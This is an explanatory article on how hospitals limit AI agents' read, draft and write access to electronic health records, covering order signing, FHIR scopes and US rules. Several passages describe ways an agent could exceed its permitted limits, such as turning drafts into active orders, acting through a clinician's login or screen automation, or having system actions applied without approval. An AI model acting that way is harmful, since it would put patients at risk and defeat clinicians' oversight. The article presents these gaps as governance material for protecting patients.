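# Read and write permissions for AI agents in electronic health records

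## What counts as reading from a health record, and what counts as writing to it?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software a hospital or clinic uses to keep patients' charts and place orders for their care. Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and laboratory staff all work in it, and much of what happens to a patient in hospital starts with an entry in the record. Hospitals and software companies now connect AI agents to these records. Some agents can only look things up, while others can also prepare notes, place orders or change the chart.

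Reading means searching the record and retrieving its contents without changing them. Writing means creating, changing, cancelling or deleting anything in the record, including orders and messages. The distinction is clear enough, but writing is a difficult category because it includes actions as different as saving an unfinished note and starting an infusion.

### The record and the agent

A chart has several parts. Notes are free text, such as the admission history, daily progress notes and discharge summary. The problem list names the patient's diagnoses, the allergy list names substances that have caused reactions, and the medication list shows what the patient takes. Results include laboratory values, imaging reports and bedside measurements. Messages pass among staff and between staff and patients. Orders are instructions that other people carry out; the American Medical Association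 counts prescriptions, laboratory and imaging tests, and referrals among them. The parts depend on one another. For example, when a doctor prescribes penicillin, the software can warn of an allergy only if someone has entered it.

Charts are also very large. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks built on real cases, uses up to five years of data on 100 Stanford hospital patients. The data contain 785,207 entries, or nearly 8,000 per patient. About 563,000 of these are laboratory results and vital signs, and some 22,000 are medication orders; free-text notes are not included. One reason for wanting software that can read charts is that no doctor reads 8,000 entries before a ward round.

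An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools, in this case tools that search a health record or change it. Jiang and colleagues use a case of pneumonia to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot asked how to treat it answers with text drawn from guidelines. An agent would read the record to work out the patient's risk scores, look through earlier cultures, and check for allergies and drug interactions. It would then write to the record by queuing antibiotic orders for the physician "to review and sign".

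The nine functions given to agents in *MedAgentBench* show the same split. They worked through FHIR, the standard format and web interface that outside software uses to read and write health records. Six functions searched for patients, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders and procedures. The other three created vital sign entries, medication orders and procedure orders. None could cancel or correct an existing entry, so the test leaves out much of what writing to a record involves.

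### One order, from blood test to bedside

Suppose a patient's morning blood test shows a potassium level of 3.2 millimoles per litre. Too little or too much potassium can dangerously disrupt the heart's rhythm. *Medication Administration Safety* (2008), a chapter in a nursing handbook from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists concentrated injectable potassium among the five drugs most likely to cause serious harm when used incorrectly.

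In one *MedAgentBench* task, the agent must check the latest potassium level and, if it is below a threshold, order oral potassium. The dose is 10 milliequivalents (mEq) for every 0.1 that the level is below 3.5.

dose in mEq = 10 × (3.5 − level) ÷ 0.1

A level of 3.2 gives 30 mEq. Up to this point the agent, or the doctor, has only read and calculated.

A **draft** is an entry that its author has prepared but nobody has yet approved. Somebody now fills in the drug, dose, route and timing of the potassium order. HL7, which publishes the FHIR standard, has a "draft" status for medication orders. Its *MedicationRequest Status Codes* (2023) define a draft as a request that is not yet actionable because it is unfinished or still needs sign-off, verification or an automatic check. Anyone working on the draft can drop it, and if everyone forgets it, the patient gets no potassium.

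A **pended order** is saved in the record but has no effect until an authorised person signs it. Texas Children's Hospital's *Entering and Signing Orders in EpicCare Link* (2020), a guide for outside clinics that use software from the vendor Epic, shows two buttons at the end of the order form, Pend and Sign. Pend sends the order to a folder of unsigned orders in the responsible provider's inbox, and the hospital starts processing it only after the provider signs. The provider can also stop the order at this stage. In training material from SUNY Downstate, a medical centre in New York, the signer can sign, refuse or reassign the order.

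At **sign-off**, an authorised clinician approves a draft or pended order. The order's status changes to active, and other people are then supposed to act on it. Around this time, the software runs checks known as decision support. Healthcare IT News' *IT no cure-all for prescription errors* described how order entry systems can check a prescription against the patient's condition, the usual dose, known allergies and other drugs. Most such checks only warn the clinician, who can still go ahead.

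The pharmacist checks for interactions and allergies before releasing the drug, and can hold it back and call the prescriber. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires a pharmacist to review every medication order, with limited exceptions. Its guidance for small rural hospitals, *Medication Dispensing*, does not allow software to approve selected drugs as a blanket practice. It makes exceptions to pharmacist review when waiting would harm the patient, and when one practitioner orders, prepares and gives the drug in person. If a hospital's pharmacy closes at night, the commission's *Effectively Managing Medications* requires another qualified professional to review the order. A pharmacist then reviews it when the pharmacy reopens, by which time the patient may already have taken the drug.

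**Dispensing.** The drug comes from the pharmacy or an automated cabinet on the ward, and staff can still intercept it on the way. They can also sometimes override the cabinet to get a drug sooner, and the Joint Commission has hospitals review those overrides afterwards.

Before giving a drug, the nurse checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time match the order. A nurse who doubts the order can withhold the dose and ask about it, and the patient can refuse it. But according to AHRQ, prescribers sometimes respond aggressively to nurses and pharmacists who question an order, which may discourage them from asking again.

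When a nurse charts a dose, the record stores that administration entry separately from the order. IHE's *Medication Prescription and Dispense (MPD)*, a draft specification for exchanging prescription data, uses one status to show whether an order is actionable and another to show whether the patient received the drug. An agent that finds an active potassium order therefore has to check the administration entry as well to learn whether the patient has had any potassium.

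After that, nobody can stop the dose, and the only option left is to monitor the patient with another blood test. HL7 has a status, "entered in error", for orders that should never have existed. Its definition includes a warning that the patient may already have taken some of the medication, which correcting the entry cannot undo.

An order passes through five or six people and programs between the signature and the swallowed tablet, and they can all miss the same thing. *Unexpected Drawbacks of Electronic Order Sets* (McGreevey, 2016) discusses a 70-year-old man with advanced prostate cancer whose potassium had fallen to 2.2. His magnesium was also low, which often needs correcting along with low potassium. A resident picked the hospital's standard set of potassium orders for that level and signed. During the infusion, the man developed a fatal heart rhythm disturbance. The hospital's old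 paper form had listed potassium and magnesium together, which served as a reminder, but the electronic version put them on separate screens.

Nothing in that account suggests that the potassium order was wrong as written. The resident failed to place a second order, and reviewers who look at the order in front of them can easily overlook one that nobody placed. The dosing rule in *MedAgentBench* includes a potassium level but no magnesium level, so an agent could follow it perfectly and repeat the resident's omission.

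### Acts that all count as writing

Drafting a note is the least risky kind of writing, provided that a clinician reads the note before it enters the chart. Filing it directly is riskier. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study on AI agents in healthcare, one participant expected "terrible mistakes" if AI documented patients' histories and put them straight into permanent records with no human oversight. This is one interviewee's prediction, but it is plausible because a false diagnosis in the history would reach every later reader, human or machine.

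Leaving an order pending and signing it can be one click apart. Northern Light Health's *Use the Ordering Provider Window* (2025), a guide for staff of a US health system, shows a form with two options. "Order" makes the order active immediately, and "Proposal" makes it active only after the provider signs. An agent permitted to use "Order" has far more power than one limited to "Proposal", even if the drug, dose and patient are identical.

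Cancelling an order also counts as writing. In FHIR, a medication order becomes "cancelled" if someone withdraws it before the first dose and "stopped" if someone ends it permanently partway through. Health PEI's *Order Actions*, a Canadian training sheet for physicians, says that the original entry always stays in the record, with the cancellation noted, and that physicians must telephone the department about laboratory orders already dispatched. Changing an order can be as formal as placing one. In Oracle's *Modify an Active Order from the Medications and Orders Page*, the user reviews any interaction messages and signs again.

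It is tempting to treat cancelling as the safe direction, since it takes a drug away. But the Joint Commission's guidance on pharmacist review expressly does not apply to discontinuing orders, so a cancellation can pass with fewer checks than a new prescription. Suppose an agent finds two potassium orders, takes one for a duplicate and cancels both. No tablet arrives at the bedside for the nurse to question. Missed doses do harm people: *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors and Developing Safeguards*, an analysis of 440 reported incidents in critical care, counted 41 omitted medicines, of which 12 had consequences for the patient, one of them serious. (Those are incidents that staff noticed and reported, so they give no rate.)

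Other writes don't involve an order, and may take effect without a pharmacist or nurse checking them first. Editing the allergy list changes which warnings future prescribers will see, and deleting a true allergy removes a safeguard without alerting anyone. Sending a message gives a patient advice they may act on within minutes. Releasing a result lets the patient read it, perhaps before a doctor has explained it.

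*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centres, grades agents' actions in roughly this way. Reading needs no human approval, and approval is optional for routing a message to a clinical queue. A clinician must approve each draft message to a patient. Updating the problem or medication list, like placing an order, needs explicit approval every time. The chapter presents these tiers as illustrative, and they are based more on judgement than on measured harm. Still, treating list edits like orders makes sense because later orders rely on the lists.

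### Four levels of access

An agent's permission to act on a record can stand at one of four levels.

| Level | What the agent may do | With a potassium level of 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search and retrieve | Finds the result and reports it |
| Draft | Also prepare notes, messages and pended orders, which have no effect until a clinician signs | Pends 30 mEq for the doctor to sign, change or refuse |
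| Write with sign-off | Also make effective changes, each one only after a clinician has approved it | Asks the doctor, then places the active order |
| Write without sign-off | Make effective changes with no approval of the individual action | Places the active order; staff learn of it afterwards |

An agent that drafts inside the record is technically writing to it, because a pended order (one saved but not yet signed) is a new entry. Drafting has a separate permission level because the entry doesn't affect the patient's care until someone signs it.

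At both the draft level and the write-with-sign-off level, the doctor sees a proposal and approves it. The levels differ when the approval step fails. At the draft level, the agent cannot make an order active, so an unread order stays in the inbox. At the third level, write with sign-off, the agent can make the order active, and only the surrounding procedure makes it wait. This level exists partly because some changes, such as an edit to an allergy, often take effect as soon as someone saves them, with no pending version.

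Research systems already make proposals of this kind. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes an agent that chooses from a fixed set of options and records the evidence and probabilities behind its choice, so that a clinician can approve, modify or reject the proposed order. The evaluation used past cases, so it did not test how clinicians would respond to such proposals on a working ward.

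The fourth level is also no longer purely theoretical. A survey in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) asked respondents whether they would support AI agents prescribing without clinician sign-off, with separate questions for medically complex patients and for all others. If agents did prescribe this way, a pharmacist and a nurse would normally still see a drug order before the patient got the drug, but they might never see a cancelled order, an edited allergy entry or a sent message.

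*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) points out that reading has its own risks, since a summary can influence a decision even when the agent places no order. A hospital therefore needs to determine which of the four levels the evidence supports for each kind of act, and how much of the protection at that level comes from the people and software meant to catch mistakes.

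## Which people may write orders and chart entries, and under whose authority?

Hospitals already sort their staff into something like these four levels. A medical student can prepare an order but not activate it, a nurse can start certain treatments under a written protocol, and a resident (a qualified doctor in specialist training) can sign an order that takes effect immediately. In the US, many of the rules behind these permissions come from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, which pays only hospitals that meet its conditions of participation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the programme and issues a manual to the inspectors who check hospitals against those conditions.

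### Licences, privileges and logins

A state licence determines a clinician's scope of practice, meaning what members of that profession may legally do. Clinicians also need the hospital's permission, known as privileges. Under *A-0363* (2011), a section of the CMS manual, a hospital's governing body grants privileges to individual practitioners after the medical staff review each person's qualifications. All care must be provided by a practitioner working within those privileges or on that practitioner's orders. A licensed dermatologist may therefore lack the authority to order chemotherapy.

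The record software turns these decisions into role-based permissions. Each login has a role, such as nurse, student or attending physician (the senior doctor responsible for the patient), which determines which functions the user can use. The software only copies decisions people make elsewhere, so someone has to update it when a resident leaves or a licence lapses. Roles also limit what staff can read, mostly to protect privacy.

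Loyola University Chicago's *Epic Updates* (2008) describes how order changes worked for medical students. A student who tried to sign a change to an existing order got an alert that the change must be pended, and the original order stayed active until a resident signed the change. Students who tried to discontinue an order got the same alert. This protects patients from students' mistakes, but it also means that an order for a dangerously high dose stays active after a student pends a correction, so the student needs to find the resident. An agent limited to drafts would be in the same position and would need a way to reach a doctor quickly.

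Hospitals can restrict chart entries less than orders. Henry Ford Health's *Medical Students Use of Electronic Medical Records* lets students edit the medication, allergy and problem lists, but their inpatient orders stay pended until a supervising physician reviews them. A supervisor must also review the list edits, though an allergy edit may already have taken effect by then.

### What a signature commits the signer to

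Medicare requires someone to authenticate every entry in the record, which in practice means signing it. CMS's *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009) requires the author to take a specific action to verify that the entry is theirs, or their responsibility, and that it is accurate. It also prohibits people from lending their signing code to someone else or signing an entry they cannot see. A hospital cannot treat an entry as signed just because a doctor fails to object to it within a set time.

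CMS had rubber stamps and untranscribed dictation in mind, but the last rule would also exclude a tempting design for AI agents, in which an order counts as approved unless the doctor objects within ten minutes. The rules are old but still current, as CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) lists dozens of revised sections of the manual, but not those on signatures, verbal orders or standing orders.

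A **co-signature** is a second signature, from a supervisor. CMS lets state law and hospital policy determine when residents and non-physicians need one. The University of Pittsburgh's *Counter-Signature of Medical Student Entries in Medical Records* makes supervisors accountable for the student entries they countersign. But according to the AMA's *Are physicians required to redocument non-physician entries in the patient record?*, teaching physicians can verify parts of a student's documentation with only a signature and a date. A signature therefore establishes who is responsible, but is much weaker evidence that the signer read the entry carefully.

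Signing rules are strictest for controlled drugs such as opioids. The eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010), part of the US government's online code of regulations, requires prescribers to sign with two of three factors: something they know, such as a password; something they are, such as a fingerprint; and a device they have that is separate from the computer. A prescriber who fails to keep these factors secure can lose their registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

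The screen must show the patient, drug, strength, quantity and directions, and the prescriber must mark each prescription as ready to sign. If anyone changes those details, the prescriber must review them again. The prescriber can sign several prescriptions with one two-factor authentication, but under the eCFR's *Requirements for signing a controlled substance prescription* they must all be for the same patient.

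Changing who can sign prescriptions for controlled substances takes two people, and eCFR rules for medical practices require at least one of them to check the prescriber's DEA registration and state authorisation. An assistant may type in the details of a prescription, but the prescriber remains responsible for it. An AI agent could therefore at most fill in an opioid prescription for a doctor to sign. The rules are good at establishing who signed, but they were a response to theft and misuse, and two-factor signing doesn't show that the dose is right.

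### Orders that take effect before the doctor signs

A nurse can act on a verbal order before the prescriber signs it. Suppose a surgeon in the middle of an operation tells a ward nurse by telephone to give a patient potassium. Under *A-0454*, the relevant section of the CMS manual, the nurse should read the order back, and date, time and sign it, before giving the potassium. The surgeon should sign as soon as possible afterwards. Where state law and hospital policy permit, another practitioner caring for the patient may sign instead, but takes on responsibility for the order.

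CMS once required the signature within 48 hours. It dropped that limit in the rule *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions* (2012) and left the deadline to state law. Hospitals must still get orders signed "promptly". Medicare's nursing rule, *Condition of participation* (eCFR), allows verbal orders only if staff use them infrequently.

A **standing order** goes further by letting staff start treatment before a doctor has considered the particular patient. *A-0457* (2013), the manual's section on standing orders, gives as one example a protocol that lets nurses start potassium replacement themselves. Each protocol must give specific criteria for starting treatment, such as a diagnosis or a clinical situation, and must not require staff to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice. The nurse records the order when starting it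 or as soon as possible afterwards, and a practitioner then signs it. The practitioner must be able to change the order, cancel it or refuse to sign it. Flu and pneumococcal vaccines do not need this signature.

Refusing to sign is a limited safeguard because the patient may have taken the tablet hours earlier. Most of the protection has to come from the protocol and the nurse who applies it.

AMA's *Is order entry a physician-only EHR task?* describes a more cautious model, in which staff may place orders independently only when a standing order or simple algorithm is enough to make the decision, as with vaccines, routine screening and quick tests done on the spot. A written policy specifies the test or vaccine in advance, and usually the diagnosis code. Staff may not independently order prescription drugs, referrals, procedures or expensive scans. For the permitted orders, a practice can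 choose whether staff sign alone, sign with a co-signature or only pend the order.

### Scribes and students

Scribes accompany doctors and type up the visit for them. Horty Springer (2012), a law firm that advises hospitals, reported that the Joint Commission did not support scribes entering orders, "due to the additional risk added to the process". The commission had changed its position by 2018. Its *Documentation Assistance Provided By Scribes* allows scribes to enter orders at a physician's direction and encourages them to repeat each order back, especially for new drugs. Scribes without authority to submit an order should leave it pending until qualified staff have verified it.

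The commission based this guidance on a literature review and visits to two organisations, which does not prove that the arrangement is safe. It identified specific problems, including scribes working under the physician's login and physicians failing to check what scribes had entered. Both could easily recur with AI agents. If an agent writes under a doctor's login, people who read the record later can't tell whether the doctor or the agent chose the dose.

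The AMA says that staff who enter orders for a physician must not do any medical decision making, which includes selecting the order, linking it to a diagnosis and supplying the reason for it.

Medical students, by contrast, are learning to make such decisions. In Northern Light Health's *Medical Student* (2025), a guide to outpatient orders, the student picks an order and enters the supervising physician's name, and the software selects "Proposal". The student then clicks "Sign", but the order still needs the supervisor's approval.

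In Canada, the University of Saskatchewan's *Order Writing Policy* follows the same principle but relies more on people to enforce it. Students write on an order form, and a physician or other approved prescriber must document agreement, or confirm by telephone, before the pharmacy or nurses act. A pharmacist or nurse has to notice if the agreement is missing, whereas in the American examples the software holds the order back.

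### The committees behind the rules

Medicare's rule on records, in the eCFR's *Condition of participation*, requires a hospital's medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders to approve standing orders and review them regularly. CMS accepts a yearly review and expects the reviewers to check for changes in national guidelines and for preventable harm to patients. It also requires the hospital to show that each standing order has a sound basis.

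Hospitals usually divide this kind of work among several committees, though the names and duties vary:

- The **pharmacy and therapeutics committee**, whose members include physicians, pharmacists and nurses, decides which drugs the hospital stocks and sets conditions on their use.
- An **order set committee** reviews the electronic menus from which doctors pick groups of orders.
- A **decision support committee** decides which warnings the software shows, and which to retire.

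The chief medical information officer, usually a doctor, links these committees with the people who build and maintain the software. An order set committee is meant to catch changes like the split screens in McGreevey's fatal potassium case.

The committee can see when someone edits an order set, but an AI agent may start choosing different doses after its vendor updates the underlying model, even if no order set changes. Hospitals have some general guidance on AI, such as the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. Each hospital still needs to decide which committee to tell about a model update, and whether the agent keeps its permissions while that committee reviews the update.

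### Is an agent more like a scribe, a nurse or a resident?

| Role | What the person decides | When the order takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe who pends | Nothing; types what the physician has chosen | After the physician signs |
| Medical student | Which order to propose | After a resident or physician signs |
| Nurse on a protocol | Whether the patient meets the written criteria | At once, with a signature afterwards |
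| Resident | Which order to place | At once, with a co-signature if policy requires one |

An agent that can only pend orders most resembles a scribe, but its mistakes may be harder for a physician to notice. A physician checks a scribe's entry against what they intended to order, so a wrong dose tends to stand out. An agent that reads a potassium level of 3.2 and pends 30 mEq has chosen the drug, the dose and the reason, which the AMA says scribes must leave to the physician. The doctor who opens that order may not have thought about the patient's potassium at all, and on a busy morning they may trust the agent instead of studying the chart.

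A medical student's proposed order is a closer match to an agent's, because the student has made part of the decision. But a student follows only a handful of patients, and the supervisor learns over several weeks which mistakes that student makes. An agent could pend orders for every patient in the hospital in a single morning.

A nurse following a protocol is the obvious precedent for letting an agent act first and get a signature later. The potassium rule in *MedAgentBench* resembles a replacement protocol, since its threshold and dose leave little to judgement. But CMS requires every use of a standing order to be medically appropriate for that patient. A nurse can help judge this at the bedside by noticing that a patient is too drowsy to swallow, or has barely passed urine since yesterday, which matters because failing kidneys cannot clear extra potassium. The agent has only the chart,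 which may not yet record these signs. And if a rule needs no judgement, ordinary software can apply it more predictably than a language model.

Residents have the most freedom of the three. CMS doesn't require specific criteria before a resident starts a standing order, because residents are physicians. Their authority rests on a medical degree, supervision and personal accountability, and a hospital can retrain or suspend a resident who does badly. A lower error rate alone therefore wouldn't justify giving an agent the same freedom. Even if lawmakers make exceptions for software that prescribes, an agent has no licence to lose, so the people and organisations that deploy it must be responsible for what it does.

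Equal error rates can also come with very different risks. If a group of residents and an agent each get 1 order in 200 wrong, each will make 50 errors over 10,000 orders. The residents' errors will mostly be unrelated, such as a misplaced decimal or an order for the wrong patient. The agent's 50 could all be the same error, such as ordering the full potassium dose for every patient with kidney failure. A single correction can fix a repeated error everywhere, but someone has to spot the pattern first.

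All of these human permissions also apply to one order at a time. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, argue that because an agent carries out a sequence of actions, hospitals must govern the whole sequence as well as the answer. For example, an agent with permission to cancel and place orders might cancel an old potassium order and then stall before placing the new one, leaving the patient without potassium.

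A flaw in an agent can affect every patient whose care depends on it, so in reach an agent is more like an order set than a member of staff. That is a reason for the committees that already review order sets to review agents too. But a committee cannot read a language model line by line as it can an order set, so it would have to test the agent on past cases, repeat the tests after each update, and restrict which orders the agent's account can place.

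## How is software given read or write access?

A hospital can enforce some of an agent's limits in software before the agent opens any charts. Outside programs usually access the record through the FHIR standard, and a companion standard, SMART on FHIR, defines how they sign in and get permissions. The EHR then checks each request against those permissions. These checks work well for blocking access to whole categories of data, but they are much less useful for distinguishing safe orders from dangerous ones.

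### From registration to the first request

Suppose a hospital wants to connect an agent that looks for low potassium levels and prepares orders. There are five steps:

1. The developer registers the agent with the EHR's authorization server, the program that hands out permissions, and receives a client ID for it.
2. The hospital's IT staff enable that client ID and choose which FHIR functions the agent can use.
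3. A clinician signs in and authorises the agent to act for them. Alternatively, the agent signs in with a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person.
4. The server issues an access token, a temporary pass that lists the agent's scopes. Each scope names a type of record and what the agent may do with it.
5. The agent attaches the token to every request, and the EHR accepts or refuses each one.

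OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes how to set up a read-only connection. A hospital's Epic team finds the app by its client ID and enables it, first in a test environment and later with real records. Each clinician then signs in with their own Epic account, and the app can open only the charts the clinician could already open.

Registration is weak evidence that an app is safe. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC) certifies record software in the US, and its *HL7 FHIR API Criterion at § 170.315(g)(10)* specifies that registration is not a form of vetting. The hospital has to do its own assessment before enabling the app.

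The server can also grant less than the agent requested. In an example from an early draft of version 2 of HL7's *SMART App Launch*, an app that asks for full access to a patient's allergies might get full access, read-only access, or nothing. Developers should check which permissions the agent received, or it could find out halfway through a task that it lacks one it needs.

An EHR can reject a request even when the agent has a valid scope for it. *Authorization Scopes*, a developer guide from the vendor Greenway Health, explains that scopes cannot give an app more access than its user has. If the user cannot view clinical information, the app can't either, whatever scopes its token lists. A request made for a signed-in user must therefore be allowed by both the agent's scopes and the user's own permissions.

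### How to read a scope

A scope in SMART version 2 specifies whose data it covers, the type of record, and the permitted operations. Record types have FHIR names, such as MedicationRequest for a medication order. The operations are written as a string of letters, with c for create, r for read, u for update, d for delete and s for search. Reading fetches an entry that the program can already identify, and searching finds entries that match a description.

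| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` | Read and search one patient's medication orders |
| `user/MedicationRequest.rs` | Read and search the orders of every patient the signed-in user can see |
| `user/MedicationRequest.cruds` | Also create, update and delete orders, wherever that user could |
| `system/MedicationRequest.cruds` | Do all of this across the data the hospital has opened to the program, with no user signed in |

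According to the current version of HL7's *SMART App Launch*, an app with user-level scopes works with permissions that a person has delegated to it, while system-level scopes are for programs that run with no user directly involved. An agent with system-level access could check every potassium result in the hospital overnight. But no clinician's permissions would limit it, so its limits depend on how carefully the hospital configured its account.

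Permission to write does not include permission to read. An agent with only `patient/MedicationRequest.c` could order potassium without being able to see that the patient already has an order for it. Removing read access from an agent that writes can therefore make it more dangerous.

Scopes also often grant more access than a program needs. In HL7's example, an app that adds blood pressure readings needs permission to create "observations". Laboratory results are observations too, so the same app could file a false potassium level, and doctors would then treat the patient for it. Version 2 lets a server narrow a scope by adding a filter, and HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* recommends that a program request only vital signs if it needs nothing else.

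Version 1 had only "read" and "write", and "write" combined creating, updating and deleting. An agent that needs to add notes on an older system may therefore also get permission to delete them. Both versions have a wildcard, so `user/*.cruds` covers every type of record the user can access, including types the vendor adds to the interface later.

### Why a draft needs its own permission

A MedicationRequest (HL7) carries both the request to supply a drug and the instructions for giving it. In simplified form, the potassium order might look like this:

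```
resourceType: MedicationRequest
status:       draft
intent:       order
medication:   potassium chloride, oral
dose:         30 mEq
subject:      Patient/123
```

A request's status shows what stage it has reached, and its intent shows how much authority it carries. A request with the intent "proposal" suggests a treatment without authorising anyone to give it, while one with the intent "order" authorises others to act. A proposal can have the status "active", which means only that the suggestion is still open, so software that checks the status alone could treat it as an order.

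Changing "draft" to "active" in the example turns the request into a live order for 30 mEq of potassium. The letter c in a scope permits both versions, because both create a MedicationRequest. Scopes therefore don't automatically separate an agent that drafts orders from one that places them, though a hospital would care about this distinction most.

In the version 2 grammar, a scope such as `user/MedicationRequest.c?status=draft` could limit the agent to creating drafts. But the only filter that the early draft of the standard required servers to support was on an entry's category, so a hospital can't assume that its EHR would enforce one on status. The hospital would also have to restrict the agent's updates, or the agent could create a draft and then change its status to active.

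It is safer for the EHR to enforce the rule itself. It could reject any order from the agent's account that is not a draft, and any attempt by that account to activate a draft. Hospital staff can test this before the agent goes live by having it try to place an active order for a fictional patient.

### Advice cards and automatic changes

An agent can also propose changes without sending a write request. The HL7 standard *CDS Hooks* lets an EHR request advice from an outside service at set moments, such as when a doctor opens a chart, selects an order or signs one. The service should respond within about half a second. A language model that works through several steps would have difficulty meeting that limit, so it might have to prepare its advice in advance.

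The service replies with cards. Each card has a one-sentence summary and an urgency level, and may include suggestions that the doctor can accept with a click. A suggestion contains one or more actions that create, update or delete entries. In McGreevey's fatal potassium case, a card about the low magnesium could have appeared as the resident signed, with a suggestion to add a magnesium order.

If a suggestion has several actions, the doctor accepts all of them together. HL7 recommends that the EHR process them as a FHIR transaction, in which either every change succeeds or none does. If an agent suggested replacing a potassium order, an EHR that followed this recommendation would not cancel the old order without creating the new one.

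The EHR can report to the service whether the doctor accepted or dismissed a card, but it does not report cards that the doctor ignored. A developer who calculates an acceptance rate from these reports would leave out every ignored card and overestimate how often doctors accept the advice.

CDS Hooks also has **system actions**. Like suggestions, these can create, update or delete entries, but the EHR may apply them without showing the user a card or waiting for a click. A change request to HL7 describes an administrative use, adding an insurer's coverage requirements to an order, but the format does not restrict system actions to such minor additions. The EHR's configuration determines which ones it applies, so a permissive configuration could let a service delete an order without approval.

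The service does not need a write scope for these changes, because the EHR makes them on its behalf. The sample token in HL7's specification only allows the service to read patient details and observations. A hospital that looked only at that token would classify the service as read-only, even if the EHR applied the service's system actions automatically. The hospital should therefore ask the vendor which system actions the EHR accepts, and switch off any that change treatment.

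### What US rules require vendors to offer

Several federal programmes require healthcare providers to use certified record software. To be certified, a vendor must offer a FHIR interface through which authorised outside apps can read records, for one patient or for many. ONC explicitly excludes writing from this requirement, so vendors decide which writes to accept for each type of record. Epic and Oracle Health, two of the largest hospital vendors, both let approved apps file certain entries, such as notes and allergies, but the certification rule does not require them to accept orders.

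Vendors also have legal grounds for refusing some writes. US rules against "information blocking" restrict when vendors and healthcare providers can deny access to health data. McDermott Will & Schulte's *ASTP's HTI-5 relaxes certification criteria while tightening information blocking exceptions* explains that one exception lets them refuse certain third-party requests to write to certified software. ONC proposed removing that ground for refusal in its draft HTI-5 rule. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation*, the draft would also have defined "access" and "use" of health data to include access and use by autonomous AI systems. Together, these changes would have made it harder to refuse write requests from AI agents.

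ONC released the final HTI-5 rule in October 2026 but put off its decisions on information blocking (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, welcomed the delay. The existing ground for refusal therefore remains, at least for now.

The draft would also have removed the certification criteria for authentication, access control and authorization, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). ONC argued that these criteria did not match the federal privacy and security rules that most of the software's users must already follow. But scopes depend on access controls to enforce them, and a hospital cannot easily inspect those controls itself. ONC ultimately cut 14 of 60 criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, and kept all the privacy and security requirements,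 according to Gayed's investment newsletter, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (2026). It did drop the "model cards" that describe AI tools, so hospitals have less standard information about the tools they are connecting.

Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* describes the slimmed-down programme as a foundation for future FHIR requirements. Those might eventually cover write access, but for now a hospital that wants an agent to write orders depends on what its vendor offers.

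### Where scopes fall short

An agent that uses a clinician's login can inherit everything that clinician is allowed to do. Josh Mandel, who co-wrote SMART, explained in FHIR Chat's *scopes* (2016) that a user-level write scope covers whatever the user is allowed to edit. Suppose a medical student and an attending physician use the same agent with the same broad scopes. The EHR might hold the student's orders for a signature but let the attending's take effect at once. The agent's mistakes would then be most dangerous when the most senior doctors use it, and they may also have the least time to check for them.

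Some agents bypass the programming interface and operate the EHR's screens, clicking and typing as a person would. Hospitals already use simpler software of this kind, known as robotic process automation. *HTI-5*, healthapiguy's commentary on the draft rule, noted how often ONC referred to such automation and to AI agents. An agent that works through the screens has no token, so scopes do not apply to it. Only the role attached to its login limits what it can do, and if that role can sign orders, the agent can click Sign as well as Pend. A hospital can reduce this risk by giving the agent its own login, with a role that cannot sign.

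Scopes also limit the types of record software can access, but they don't check whether an order is clinically appropriate. Software with permission to create medication orders can order 300 mEq of potassium as well as 30, and a filter cannot include a condition such as "unless the patient's kidneys are failing". The EHR's own dose checks might catch the error if the vendor runs them on orders that arrive through the interface.

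Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes taking away the agent's power to carry out high-risk actions. The agent would first declare the intended action, such as prescribing a controlled drug, and receive a unique number for that request. It would then collect signed confirmations from separate systems, which in this example are the health record, a drug interaction checker and a register of prescribers' licences. Each confirmation carries the request number and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse an old one. The prescription goes ahead only after a separate program checks the signatures and applies fixed rules.

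This is a good way to ensure that a required check has happened, because the agent cannot forge another system's signature. Someone still has to choose the right checks. The rules in the prescribing example cover the patient's age, drug interactions and the prescriber's authority, but not the dose, so a tenfold overdose could pass. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept and acknowledges that a confirmation can be wrong, or go out of date before the action takes place.

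### A separate identity and an audit trail

An agent should have its own identity in the record, even when it works for a particular clinician. Otherwise it recreates the problem of scribes working under a physician's login. A separate identity also lets the hospital suspend the agent without locking the clinician out.

SMART already supports this in part. Each agent can have its own client ID and prove its identity with a cryptographic key. HL7 also defines a way for other software to look up the scopes, user and patient linked to a token. A system can use this information to log that an agent prepared an order on behalf of a named doctor.

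The permissions get harder to follow when one agent passes work to another. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that access systems usually look only at the last program in the chain, and so lose track of whose authority it is using. Tallam's design gives that program only the permissions that everyone in the chain has:

effective permissions = doctor's ∩ first agent's ∩ second agent's

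Suppose the doctor can read, draft and sign, the first agent can read and draft, and the second agent can only read. The second agent does not gain permission to draft or sign just because the doctor started the task. In tests, the core software calculated these permissions correctly on every trial and took less than ten microseconds per decision, so speed is no reason to avoid this method. Tallam has not yet tested the full design with a working agent.

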